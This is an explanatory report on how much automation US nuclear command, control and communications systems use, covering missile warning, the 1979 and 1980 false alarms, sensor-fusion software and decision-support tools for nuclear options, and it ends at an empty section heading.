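# Automation in nuclear command and control: what warning systems, drones and cyber defences already do without human input

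## The parts of nuclear command and control, and how to judge what a machine does alone

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors, networks and command posts through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and directs its nuclear forces. Specialists usually call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. The American system exists so that the president, and nobody else, can order the use of nuclear weapons at any time, even after an attack has destroyed part of the network.

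*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from a US think tank, describes the system as a patchwork that nobody designed as a whole. In the 1950s the United States and Canada built a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle to detect Soviet bombers, and one of the first computer networks linked the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles against them. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that those radars could not detect and that could reach America in under thirty minutes, so the US Air Force added missile-warning radars and, in the 1970s, infrared satellites. Computers have done part of the work almost from the beginning, but how much they do alone differs from one part of the system to the next.

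### Five functions and some 250 components

The US Department of Defense divides nuclear command and control into five functions. They appear in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the department's public handbook on nuclear weapons, and in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's older charter for the system, *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007).

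| Function | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on friendly and enemy forces | Infrared satellites and radars that detect missile launches |
| Planning | Preparing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Matching weapons to targets |
| Decision-making | Review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving weapons | The emergency conference between commanders and the president |
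| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to use, stop or disable weapons, and preventing unauthorised use | The coded order to missile crews |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces | Crew training and repairs |

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, divided the functions slightly differently, treating warning and the description of an attack as a separate function. Cortino and Murphy add that in a crisis the five functions would be hard to tell apart, as people worked under time pressure with conflicting information.

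The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the equipment as "what some estimate as 250" separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The main command posts are in the Pentagon and at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces. Aircraft can take over if an attack destroys those posts. Warnings and orders travel by telephone line, undersea cable, radio and satellite. The Department of Defense expects nuclear explosions to disrupt some of these links for minutes to hours. The crews of the missiles, submarines and bombers receive the orders. Any single working part, such as a warning satellite's software or a network monitor, is a sub-system. Much of the equipment is old, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising it would cost $154 billion over ten years.

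### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Engineers and officers call this the always/never requirement. The first half is also called positive control, and the second half negative control.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the handbook, sets numerical limits for "never" in the warhead itself. The chance of a nuclear detonation before the enabling and arming signals arrive may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million for a weapon caught in an accident. Designers meet these limits mostly with passive hardware. A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that set off the explosion, and two switches called stronglinks control whether energy can pass through it. One operates only on a coded signal of human intent,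 which designers may not store inside the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The other typically operates when sensors register the expected flight path. The warhead also needs a part called a weaklink to explode. This part fails early in a fire or crash, so the weapon becomes inert before the barrier gives way.

"Always" depends on the whole chain from the president to the crew, and few numbers for that chain are public. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, studied a partly redacted Strategic Command instruction that his institute obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message (the coded, authenticated message that carries a nuclear order) and complete every step in time. But planners leave that probability out when they calculate whether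 a warhead will reach its target. Hayes infers that nobody knows the overall probability that an order would produce the intended strike. His inference may go too far, since planners could combine the numbers in a document that is still secret, but it fits the calculation he examined.

The two halves of the requirement conflict most sharply when communications fail. A fail-safe design does nothing when it loses contact with the leadership, so an enemy who cuts communications might escape retaliation. A fail-deadly design moves towards retaliation when it loses contact, so a broken cable can move it in that direction, as a real attack would. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the American struggle to balance the two halves back to the late 1950s, when bombers and the first long-range missiles went on alert. Anyone who automates a step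 in the chain also has to choose between these two kinds of failure for that step.

### Launch on warning and entanglement

Launch on warning means firing in response to sensor reports of an attack, before enemy warheads explode. Its appeal is clearest for missiles in fixed silos, because the enemy knows where they are and a government that waits may lose them. But leaders would have to act on sensor data alone, with part of the half-hour already gone, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. Hays recounts two false warnings of a Soviet attack, caused by a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980, that led US nuclear forces to go to a higher state of alert.

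Submarines at sea reduce the need to launch quickly, because they are hard for an enemy to find and could retaliate later. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept the ability to launch during an attack but denied that the United States relies on it. Faster detection and analysis give the president more of the half-hour to think, which is probably the best argument for automating warning. But a government that trusts its fast sensors may come to rely more on launching before impact.

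Nuclear forces share many of these sensors and networks with conventional ones, which is known as entanglement. The Congressional Research Service notes that one group of hardened communications satellites serves both kinds of force, and that some warning radars are also part of missile defence. The sharing is set to grow. Integrating NC3 is the fourth of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for a joint command network, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

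The usual worry about entanglement is that an enemy blinds a satellite to win a conventional battle and, perhaps unintentionally, blinds the nuclear warning system too. Jones, in *Counter Nuclear Command Control and Communications*, warns that a country whose NC3 comes under attack may prepare nuclear as well as conventional responses. Entanglement also matters for automation because software that a military bought for conventional operations can come to inform nuclear decisions, whether or not anyone tested it for that use.

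### Other nuclear-armed states

Most public evidence concerns the United States, and other countries' arrangements differ. Russia has its own warning satellites and radars, and its published doctrine lists reliable data on a missile launch against it as one condition for nuclear use. It also inherited a Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership has died. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first and kept most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, though US officials report that it is building towards launch on warning. India's weapons are controlled by a Nuclear Command Authority under the prime minister, and its policy is to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so instant warning matters less. The prime minister also chairs Pakistan's National Command Authority, but the army has a much larger role in running the forces than in India, and Pakistan has made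 no general promise against first use.

These differences affect which machines matter. A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles has more steps that people must carry out between a false alarm and a launch than one with missiles ready in silos. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) sorts national systems into types and argues that each creates its own dangers in a crisis.

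### Three kinds of automation

"AI" is too broad a term for the systems in this report. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military uses from target recommendation to logistics and argues that a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. It urges writers to name the specific system instead wherever they can. For NC3, a rough division into three kinds of system is mostly enough.

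Some programs follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, such as raising an alert when a heat signal passes a set threshold. The same input gives the same output, and an inspector can read the rule. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) places missile early warning in this group, with human operators checking the result. It adds that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred reasoning they could follow and verify.

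A machine-learning model trained for one task works differently. Engineers supply examples, such as thousands of satellite images with the vehicles marked, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches the marks. The resulting rule is spread over many numbers that no person wrote. Testers can measure how often the model errs on images like those in the examples, but that error rate is a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar input. This is a problem for nuclear warning because nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack to train on, so developers have to rely on test launches and simulations.

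An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. It might search several databases, run other software on what it finds and change its plan along the way. Its exact sequence of actions is hard to list in advance, so testing single outputs is not enough. Mishra and Reiner found in September 2025 that the AI entering NC3 was still built for narrow support tasks, such as predicting equipment failures, while multi-agent systems were spreading in business.

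The type of program does not determine how much power it has. A ten-line rule connected to a launcher would do far more without human input than a sophisticated agent that drafts memos for a staff officer.

### Where the person stands

Human control is usually described in three terms. A person is "in the loop" if the machine acts only after that person approves, "on the loop" if it acts unless the person stops it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can step in before it acts. Official promises about nuclear weapons refer to a human "in the loop", but governments disagree about whether the phrase is helpful. Cortino and Murphy report that the United States, in its contribution to a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, objected that "human in the loop" obscures how autonomous platforms work, since many in common use already involve very little human interaction.

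The phrase "human in the loop" also doesn't specify which part of a system's work involves a human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. A missile-defence battery might detect and track by itself, recommend a target, wait for an officer's approval and then guide the interceptor without further help. A human would then be in the loop at only one of the four stages, choosing the action.

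*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) concludes from several earlier studies that automating the choice of action tends to bring fewer benefits and more problems than automating the other three stages. This supports the common instinct to let machines collect and sort information while people decide.

Keeping a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard in the nuclear case than it looks. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, no machine chose or fired anything, but errors in the information were enough to raise the alert level. AI agents add a further difficulty. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an agent that picks which sources to query has a share in the decision, because its selection determines what information the commander has to reason from. People are also prone to automation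 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen is formally in the loop but has little control in practice.

### Five questions for any sub-system

Labels such as "autonomous" or "human-supervised" are therefore not very informative. Five plainer questions are more useful, and they apply equally well to a radar, a drone or a program that guards a network.

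1. What triggers it? The answer may be a person's command, a sensor reading, a clock or the absence of a signal.
2. What may it do without approval? Raising an alert is a different matter from disconnecting a computer or releasing a weapon.
3. How long does a person have to stop it? A right of veto that lasts half a second is no veto.
4. Can anyone reverse its action, and how quickly?
5. What does it do when it loses contact with the people in charge? It may stop, carry on with its last instructions or begin something new.

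A household circuit breaker is a good test case. It trips when too much current flows through it. A metal strip heats up and bends or, in a short circuit, an electromagnet pulls the switch open. The breaker can cut the power to one circuit without approval, and it can do nothing else. In a short circuit it trips within a small fraction of a second, too fast for a person to stop it. Anyone can reverse the action by pushing the lever back, but food in the freezer may have spoiled if nobody noticed the power was off. Losing contact doesn't affect an ordinary breaker, because it needs no outside signal.

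No one controls a circuit breaker at the moment it trips. People accept this because the breaker has a simple trigger, can take only one action and is easy to reset. The weaklink in a warhead is similar in most respects. Heat or shock sets it off without human input. The damage may be permanent, but its only effect is to prevent a detonation, so hardly anyone would want a human to have to approve it.

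A hospital's emergency generator has a switch that starts it automatically when the mains supply fails, so the switch responds to the absence of an input. That is plainly right for a hospital, and if the switch misreads a loose wire as a power cut, the result is some wasted fuel. A fully automatic fail-deadly nuclear system would work the same way, but it would launch a missile instead of starting a generator. The second and fourth questions distinguish the two cases, whereas "automatic" and "out of the loop" describe both.

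### Weighing evidence about secret systems

For many sub-systems, the public does not know the answer to one or more of the five questions. Wood and colleagues concede that writing about secret military systems takes "educated guesswork", and some guesses are better than others. It helps to check whether each claim comes from an official, a contractor or an outside analyst.

Official statements are the best evidence for policy, structure and formal rules, though they too vary in weight. A law or a military instruction is binding, whereas the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* (2020), the source of the five functions and the warhead safety limits, is, according to its foreword, unofficial and "neither authoritative nor directive". Officials' claims about performance are harder to check. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not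 once lost his connection to the nuclear forces in 27 months. In the same testimony, which Hayes quotes, he admitted that he "really can't effectively explain" why the system works so well. The record is impressive, but it covers only peacetime. Strategic Command's instruction does include one performance standard, which rates certain radio links to missile sites as satisfactory at 99 per cent connectivity and unacceptable below 96 per cent, but the actual scores are secret.

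A contractor's claim is decent evidence that a product exists and is for sale, but poor evidence of how well it works, and by itself no evidence that NC3 uses it. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, advertises software that merges satellite, radar and social-media data and automatically notifies users when conditions they have set occur. Wood and colleagues attribute this description to the company and note that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. News reports that do so are no stronger evidence than the marketing itself.

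Analysts fill the gaps with inferences, some of them very good, but a reader should trace these back to the document they rest on. For example, the Congressional Research Service attributes the figure of 250 components to unnamed estimates, while Cortino and Murphy state "over 250" as fact. They also write that at least one of the four E-4B aircraft, the president's flying command post, is in the air at all times, citing the Pentagon handbook. In the handbook's online text, the Department of Defense says only that an E-4B is "continuously ready to launch within minutes". The handbook is the better authority on this point. The difference matters because an aircraft on a runway has to receive the warning and take off before the first warheads land.

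## Detecting and assessing a missile attack

In the American warning system, machines do nearly all the work between the first sign of a launch and an officer looking at a display. Officers then judge whether the warning is real and decide whom to call. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) give one of the fullest public accounts of this process in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. They worked from open sources and inferred some of the links between steps, so their account is good evidence for the general sequence but weaker evidence for any single rule.

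### From heat signal to alert

Infrared satellites detect missile launches by the heat of the rocket's exhaust. Their sensors use wavelengths that the lower atmosphere absorbs, so little heat from the ground reaches them, while a missile that has climbed above the clouds appears as a bright moving dot. The Defense Support Program satellites, which the United States operated from 1970 until September 2026, still detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, as Albon notes in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). The satellites send their readings to the ground, where signal-processing software searches for signs of a launch and joins successive sightings into a track without human input.

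Once a missile's engines stop, software can also predict where it will land. From then on almost nothing but gravity acts on the missile, so its position and velocity at that moment determine the rest of its path. However, the prediction is very sensitive to errors in measured speed. A missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres is travelling at about seven kilometres per second when its engines stop. An error of one metre per second shifts the predicted impact by roughly six kilometres, and an error of one per cent shifts it by more than 400. An early prediction may therefore show that a missile is heading for North America but not whether it will hit a missile field or a city. The method does not work for glide vehicles that manoeuvre on the way.

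Ground radars measure a missile's path more precisely, calculating its distance, direction and speed from radio echoes, but the curve of the Earth hides the missile from them until it is well into its flight. Here too, computers steer the beam and form the tracks. Raytheon, which makes the AN/TPY-2 missile-defence radar, advertises algorithms that distinguish a warhead from the objects flying with it. Saltini and colleagues' description of these algorithms comes from the company's own pages, so it is poor evidence of how well the algorithms work.

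When the processed data pass a preset threshold, for example by showing a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, the software generates an alert, classifies it and sends it to the command posts. People choose the threshold but do not approve individual alerts. A lower threshold detects more missiles but also causes more false alarms from sources such as forest fires. Few people object to automating alerts, probably because an alert does not move any weapon and an officer can dismiss it.

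The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system then merges the tracks and alerts and characterises the attack, also automatically. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes the software that fuses warning data as "classic", or fixed-rule, AI, which fits Mishra and Reiner's account of early warning.

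### The duty officers and their conferences

The first step that requires human judgement takes place at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. The best public evidence on how officers make this judgement comes from 1979 and 1980, because false alarms in those years led to official inquiries and the government later declassified many of the papers. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events from those papers and from a report to the Senate by Senators Hart and Goldwater. The details of the procedure have probably changed since.

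Four command posts took part: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, its backup in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD received data from every warning sensor. The other three received data directly only from the satellites and the radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles. For everything else, they depended on NORAD's analysis, which appeared on a separate display.

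If something looked like a threat, the posts held a conference call, and there were three levels of these.

| Conference | Who joined | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers at the command posts | 1,500 to 2,000 times a year |
| Threat Assessment Conference | Senior commanders, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Rarely; it set off protective steps such as launching airborne command posts |
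| Missile Attack Conference | The president as well | Never before 1980, and probably never since |

The lowest level of conference was routine, occurring four or five times a day. Officers judged that fewer than 100 of these cases a year might threaten North America. The Senate report attributed all of the more than 3,000 conferences in the two years to real physical signals, such as a rocket launch, but at least two, in June 1980, came from a faulty chip.

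Under Strategic Air Command's own procedure, its duty controller could send bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines without waiting for any conference. The bombers sat on known airfields and needed every minute to escape, so the command accepted that crews would sometimes start their engines for a false alarm.

### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

Under the rule of dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles must confirm an attack. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects echoes from a solid object, and few natural events produce both signals. Two infrared satellites would not satisfy the rule, because whatever causes a false alarm in one may also cause it in the other.

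Warning radars and satellites have each made errors that the other could have exposed. In October 1960, a new US warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and its computer treated them as a missile attack. The Moon gives off no rocket plume for a satellite to detect. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled the launch of five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds into its sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. Sunlit clouds return no missile-like echo, and the Soviet radars later showed nothing.

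Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, but it is unclear at which step this rule applies. It probably governs how much confidence NORAD expresses in an attack, while a single sensor is enough to start the phone calls. A satellite can detect a launch several minutes before any radar can, so the first alert is unlikely to wait for both. Strategic Air Command did not wait for a second sensor in 1980.

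The rule also has drawbacks. If each sensor network detects 95 per cent of real attacks, and their misses are independent, both will detect only about 90 per cent. Waiting for the radars uses up part of the half-hour. An enemy who disables the radars, with drones for instance, also prevents confirmation. Dual phenomenology therefore favours "never" over "always". It also confirms only that something is flying, so two perfect sensors would both detect a research rocket.

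### The false alarms of June 1980

On 28 May 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command post showed 2,020 attacking missiles, while those at the backup command post in Maryland showed 9,000. The figures disappeared within seconds. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

At about 2.25 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. According to the Senate report, the officers telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of a launch. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller nevertheless ordered all alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. NORAD gave an all-clear at 2.28. The display went blank at about the same time, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

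The numbers reappeared at 2.31, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2.37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and two minutes later the duty officer there called a Missile Display Conference. Soon a display, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD assessed the information as false at 2.40, and the senators wrote that by then all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong.

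Yet at 2.49 the Pentagon officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off two minutes later. The president's flying command post near Washington, which had earlier taxied into position, stayed on the ground. NORAD issued a formal "no" at 2.54, and the conference ended at 2.57, 32 minutes after the first false reading. Strategic Air Command ended its own alert a minute later.

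NORAD put its computers back into the 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the error, and on 6 June the false missiles reappeared. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to start their engines again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false messages. The conference closed within minutes, but Strategic Air Command took another 13 minutes to end its alert.

A faulty computer chip that cost 47 cents caused the false alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages giving the number of incoming missiles, so that the posts could tell the circuits were working. The chip inserted the digit 2 into these messages at random. Podvig points out that this doesn't quite explain the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the six displayed on 6 June. NORAD later changed the format of the message.

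On both days, the fault was in the link that carried the combined data to the people who needed it, not in the satellites, the radars or the software that merged their data. The officers outside NORAD could see direct data from the satellites and some of the radars, which showed no attack, but they still gave a lot of weight to the display with the random numbers.

It is debatable how badly the officers performed. Nobody woke the president or prepared a missile for launch. The order to the bomber crews was easy to reverse, and the senators considered it reasonable. They said the Threat Assessment Conference was meant to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this much too generous and sees no good reason why the officers didn't end the incident before the first conference. He blames their checklists, which covered how to respond to an attack but offered no way to record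 that the equipment was behaving strangely. His case is stronger, mainly because NORAD gave its first all-clear within three minutes, yet closing the alert took longer than a Soviet missile needed to reach America.

The false alarm of November 1979 also began inside the system, when data from a training exercise got into the live warning computers and the displays showed a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the sensor sites, which had detected nothing.

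### Two sensors and one shared fault

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much dual phenomenology should help. Suppose that a satellite network and a radar network each give ten false alarms a year, that each alarm lasts ten minutes, and that the two networks err independently. If the satellites give a false alarm at noon, a false radar alarm will overlap with it if it starts between 11.50 and 12.10, a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps per year is

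10 × 10 × 20 / 525,600 ≈ 0.0038

or about one in 260 years. A government that believed either network on its own would face 20 false alarms a year. Requiring both to agree makes false alarms about 5,000 times rarer, without any improvement to the sensors.

The result holds only if the channels are independent. A common-cause failure is a single fault that corrupts several channels meant to check each other, and the equipment that merges and distributes sensor data is an obvious place for one. NORAD told the senators that "two or three times a year" a computer or a piece of communications equipment sent out false information. Nobody kept a record of these events before June 1980.

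If every such fault had displayed a convincing attack from both kinds of sensor, false confirmations would have occurred two or three times a year, more than 500 times as often as by coincidence. Most of the faults were surely much less dramatic. But even if only one in a hundred looked like a confirmed attack, 2.5 faults a year would still produce one false confirmation every 40 years, over six times the rate from coincidence. Coincidence is the bigger danger only if fewer than about one fault in 650 looks like a confirmed attack.

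A third independent sensor would hardly change this, because the fault occurs after the system combines the sensor data. Officers need a way to bypass the shared equipment, such as contacting the sensor sites directly, as they did in 1979. The 1980 alarms show that they also need permission to rely on what the sites tell them.

### Where machine learning has entered

The Federation of American Scientists held a workshop in February 2025 with 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. They broadly agreed that AI is already part of nuclear command and control, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Much of that AI consists of fixed rules. According to the workshop's report, the United States is "likely exploring" machine learning, but it is unclear whether the country is considering generative AI, the kind that writes text. The meeting was unclassified, so this is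 informed opinion and not an official inventory.

NORAD's Pathfinder is the best-documented case of machine learning near the warning system. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said in 2021 that Pathfinder uses machine learning to analyse data from military, commercial and other government systems, some of which had not been examined before. According to Air Force Times (2021), it can merge data from more than 300 sensors into one picture, and NORAD was already using it at its regional sectors, which had previously passed data by telephone. Mike Brown, who headed the Pentagon unit that helped develop it, said that officers have about 12 minutes to decide whether an attack is coming and that Pathfinder had "cut minutes off that".

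NORAD tested Pathfinder on recorded data from 2015, when a man landed a gyrocopter near the US Capitol. No single system had recognised the aircraft at the time, and VanHerck said that Pathfinder detected it easily. The test shows that merging weak signals can reveal what separate systems miss. But the developers knew what was in the data, and VanHerck did not say how many birds or balloons the software would also have flagged that day.

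Pathfinder probably has little to do with ballistic missiles. Mishra and Reiner present it as an improvement to the systems that detect incoming nuclear weapons, but their source is the same 2021 article, whose only worked example is the gyrocopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives its other name as "Air Threat Response" and quotes two NORAD generals who compared it with the command system for air defence. An Air Force spokesman quoted by Host, in *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort*, said that it takes in raw radar data. Pathfinder is relevant to nuclear warning because bombers and cruise missiles can carry nuclear weapons, but the public evidence doesn't place it in the chain that runs from infrared satellite to missile conference.

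Other projects are closer to that chain but less advanced. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would merge radar, satellite images, video and secret intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the unit wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Each alert should carry a confidence score and be able to feed processes with an analyst in the loop, processes with a human on the loop, and automated processes. The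 unit also wants the software to link directly to automated command systems.

A request of this kind is good evidence that the Pentagon wants such software, but no evidence that it has any. The software is mainly meant for missile defence, where a few seconds can decide whether an interceptor hits, but because of entanglement it could also inform nuclear warning.

### New satellites and their software

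Any new software will have to work with a changing set of satellites. With the Defense Support Program gone, the main high-orbit satellites are those of the Space-Based Infrared System, the last of which launched in 2022. The Space Force plans to add four Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites, two in geosynchronous orbit and two in polar orbit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a ground system named FORGE is to control them and process their data. Much of the automatic work described above would therefore happen there.

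The programme is late. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, expected the first launch no earlier than March 2026. Inkstick, reporting on the GAO's July 2026 review, says the first satellite was completed in January 2026, four months late. Complex software and engineering problems had added about $340 million to the cost of the sensor. In October 2026 Albon wrote that the Space Force was still preparing to field the new generation. But Saltini and colleagues had described it in July 2025 as a constellation already in orbit, citing the manufacturer's product page among their sources.

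The Space Development Agency, another part of the Space Force, is building a larger group of warning satellites in low orbit. It plans to order a new batch every two years and replace each batch after about five years. In *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), GAO urged the agency to be more realistic about the risk of delays, and found that the Pentagon was monitoring progress through contractors' schedules, with no schedule for the whole system. If the plan succeeds, many small satellites will hand off tracking of a missile from one to the next as they cross the sky. Analysts could not combine those sightings by hand in time, so the design all but requires automated tracking.

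### Russia and China

Much less is public about other countries' warning systems. Russia has replaced the satellites of Petrov's time and operates radars around its borders, so it could check one against the other as the United States does. It is not publicly known how much of the assessment Russia's software performs, or whether any of that software learns from data.

China is building up infrared satellites and large radars, and President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping it create a warning system. Saltini and colleagues expect China to adopt new technology faster because it has less Cold War equipment to work around. That inference is plausible, but it isn't evidence that China is using any such technology. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop also had little public information. They noted that the United States and China each assume the other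 is combining AI with nuclear forces. The workshop's report warns that a government may even come to believe that a rival's early-warning system can trigger launches automatically, and act on that belief in a crisis.

### Would AI reduce false alarms?

Agahi argues that AI could make warnings more accurate. It could distinguish missiles from other objects, as Northrop's software is meant to do, and compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also find unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment.

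Separating objects and comparing signatures would improve the sensors. The two-sensor example, with its invented numbers, shows how much that would achieve. Its cases with shared faults start from 2.5 faults a year, one in a hundred of which looks like a confirmed attack.

| Case | False confirmations per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent sensors, no shared faults | 0.0038 | 260 years |
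| The same sensors with shared faults | 0.029 | 35 years |
| AI removes 90% of each sensor's false alarms | 0.025 | 40 years |
| AI does this but adds one new shared fault per century | 0.035 | 29 years |
| AI leaves the sensors alone and catches half the shared faults | 0.016 | 61 years |

Sensors that are ten times better make coincidences a hundred times rarer, but the interval between false confirmations grows only from 35 years to 40, because coincidences cause few of them. Better sensors would still spare the officers some conferences, although most conferences were about real launches.

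If an AI model merges all the feeds, it becomes shared equipment, and an error in it reaches every display at once. One such error per century would more than cancel the gain. An attacker could cause the same effect by planting false data. In 1980 the numbers on the displays jumped in a way that no real attack would produce, which probably helped the officers to doubt them. A model's errors might be more convincing because the picture it produces is smooth and consistent. Podvig adds that a call to NORAD may not establish whether an attack is real if the people there don't know how the software arrived at its picture.

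The 1979 case shows a risk of comparing signatures. The exercise data looked like a Soviet attack because they were designed to, and a model trained largely on simulations might rate such data as an excellent match.

Agahi's proposal to look for broken equipment is more promising because it addresses the larger part of the risk. In this example, catching half the shared faults reduces the risk more than removing nine-tenths of the sensors' errors. The monitor would have to run on separate hardware with its own connection to the sensors, or the same fault could disable both the monitor and the system it checks. It may not need AI, since the new message format that NORAD introduced after June 1980 was a much simpler remedy. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with such simpler fixes before adopting it, but participants in its workshop knew of no official American method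 for making that comparison.

Some doubts about a warning come from expectations about how an enemy would attack rather than from the sensor data. Petrov later recalled that the Soviet computer had given its alert the highest reliability rating. He distrusted it partly because it showed only five missiles, and he didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with so few.

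## Preparing options for the decision to use nuclear weapons

Once officers believe a warning, the president needs to know which forces are ready, what they could strike, what the strike would do and how the enemy would respond. Decision-support software, which merges data, forecasts outcomes or lays out options for a human decision-maker, can help with each of these, but not equally well. It can look up whether a missile is ready and calculate its flight time from physics, but any forecast of a foreign leader's reaction is a guess, even if the software expresses it as a percentage.

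Strategic Command's planners prepare most options long before a crisis. They match weapons to targets and group the results into strikes of different sizes, from which a president can choose. When planners change the targets or build a new option after a crisis has begun, the Pentagon calls it adaptive planning.

### What the software prepares

In their 2025 primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Saltini and colleagues describe most of this software in the present tense, although here too they inferred part of it. Officials have confirmed less than the primer describes. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects many of their statements, including several by General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command.

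| Product | What Saltini and colleagues describe | What officials have stated |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness reports | Systems that track the state of the forces without anyone polling the units | Cotton wanted AI to help him learn the status of his forces faster |
| Options and their consequences | Software that quickly shows leaders their options and what each would do | Strategic Command was developing AI-enabled tools to support decisions |
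| Target lists | Software that re-ranks targets as intelligence arrives, for officers to approve | The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists adaptive planning as a function of NC3 |
| Maintenance forecasts | Not covered | A Space Force colonel said AI could use past data to predict faults and plan upgrades |

The two accounts of readiness reporting don't quite match. If software already tracked every missile, submarine and bomber without manual work, Cotton would have had little reason to say in November 2024 that AI could "shave a lot of time off" the task. Perhaps the units report automatically but his staff still assemble the reports by hand.

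The primer offers little evidence about software that presents options and their consequences. The source it recommends is a web page of the Pentagon's Physical Security Enterprise and Analysis Group, an unlikely source for information about a program used to brief a president. For simulations that let commanders test "what-if" cases, it cites an Air Force paper from 2000. Cotton's statement that his command was developing such tools is better evidence, though he did not describe what they do.

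Some predicted consequences are also less reliable than they look. A program can reliably calculate when a warhead will arrive, but its estimate of the damage depends on what the modellers chose to include. *Whole World on Fire* (Eden, 2004) showed that for decades American planners calculated damage from blast and largely left out fire, which can destroy a larger area but is harder to predict. A president who saw those figures could not have told from the screen that anything was missing.

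Saltini and colleagues are least consistent about target lists. They write in one passage that the system "automatically adjusts" the list as it detects troop movements or new threats, and elsewhere that AI "would enable" this in future. They rely partly on the word "adaptive" in the 2022 review, but planners can adapt a plan with ordinary databases and a lot of staff. They also predict AI in a Navy data link, though they acknowledge that its manufacturer doesn't mention AI. The safest reading is that officers can change targets during a crisis with the help of computers. It is not publicly known whether any software reorders a nuclear target list by itself.

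Maintenance forecasts carry the least risk. If a program wrongly predicts that a radio will fail, technicians replace a working part. A mistake matters more if it enters the readiness report, because a missile wrongly listed as out of service may be left out of the options.

### Strategic Command's plans in 2025 and 2026

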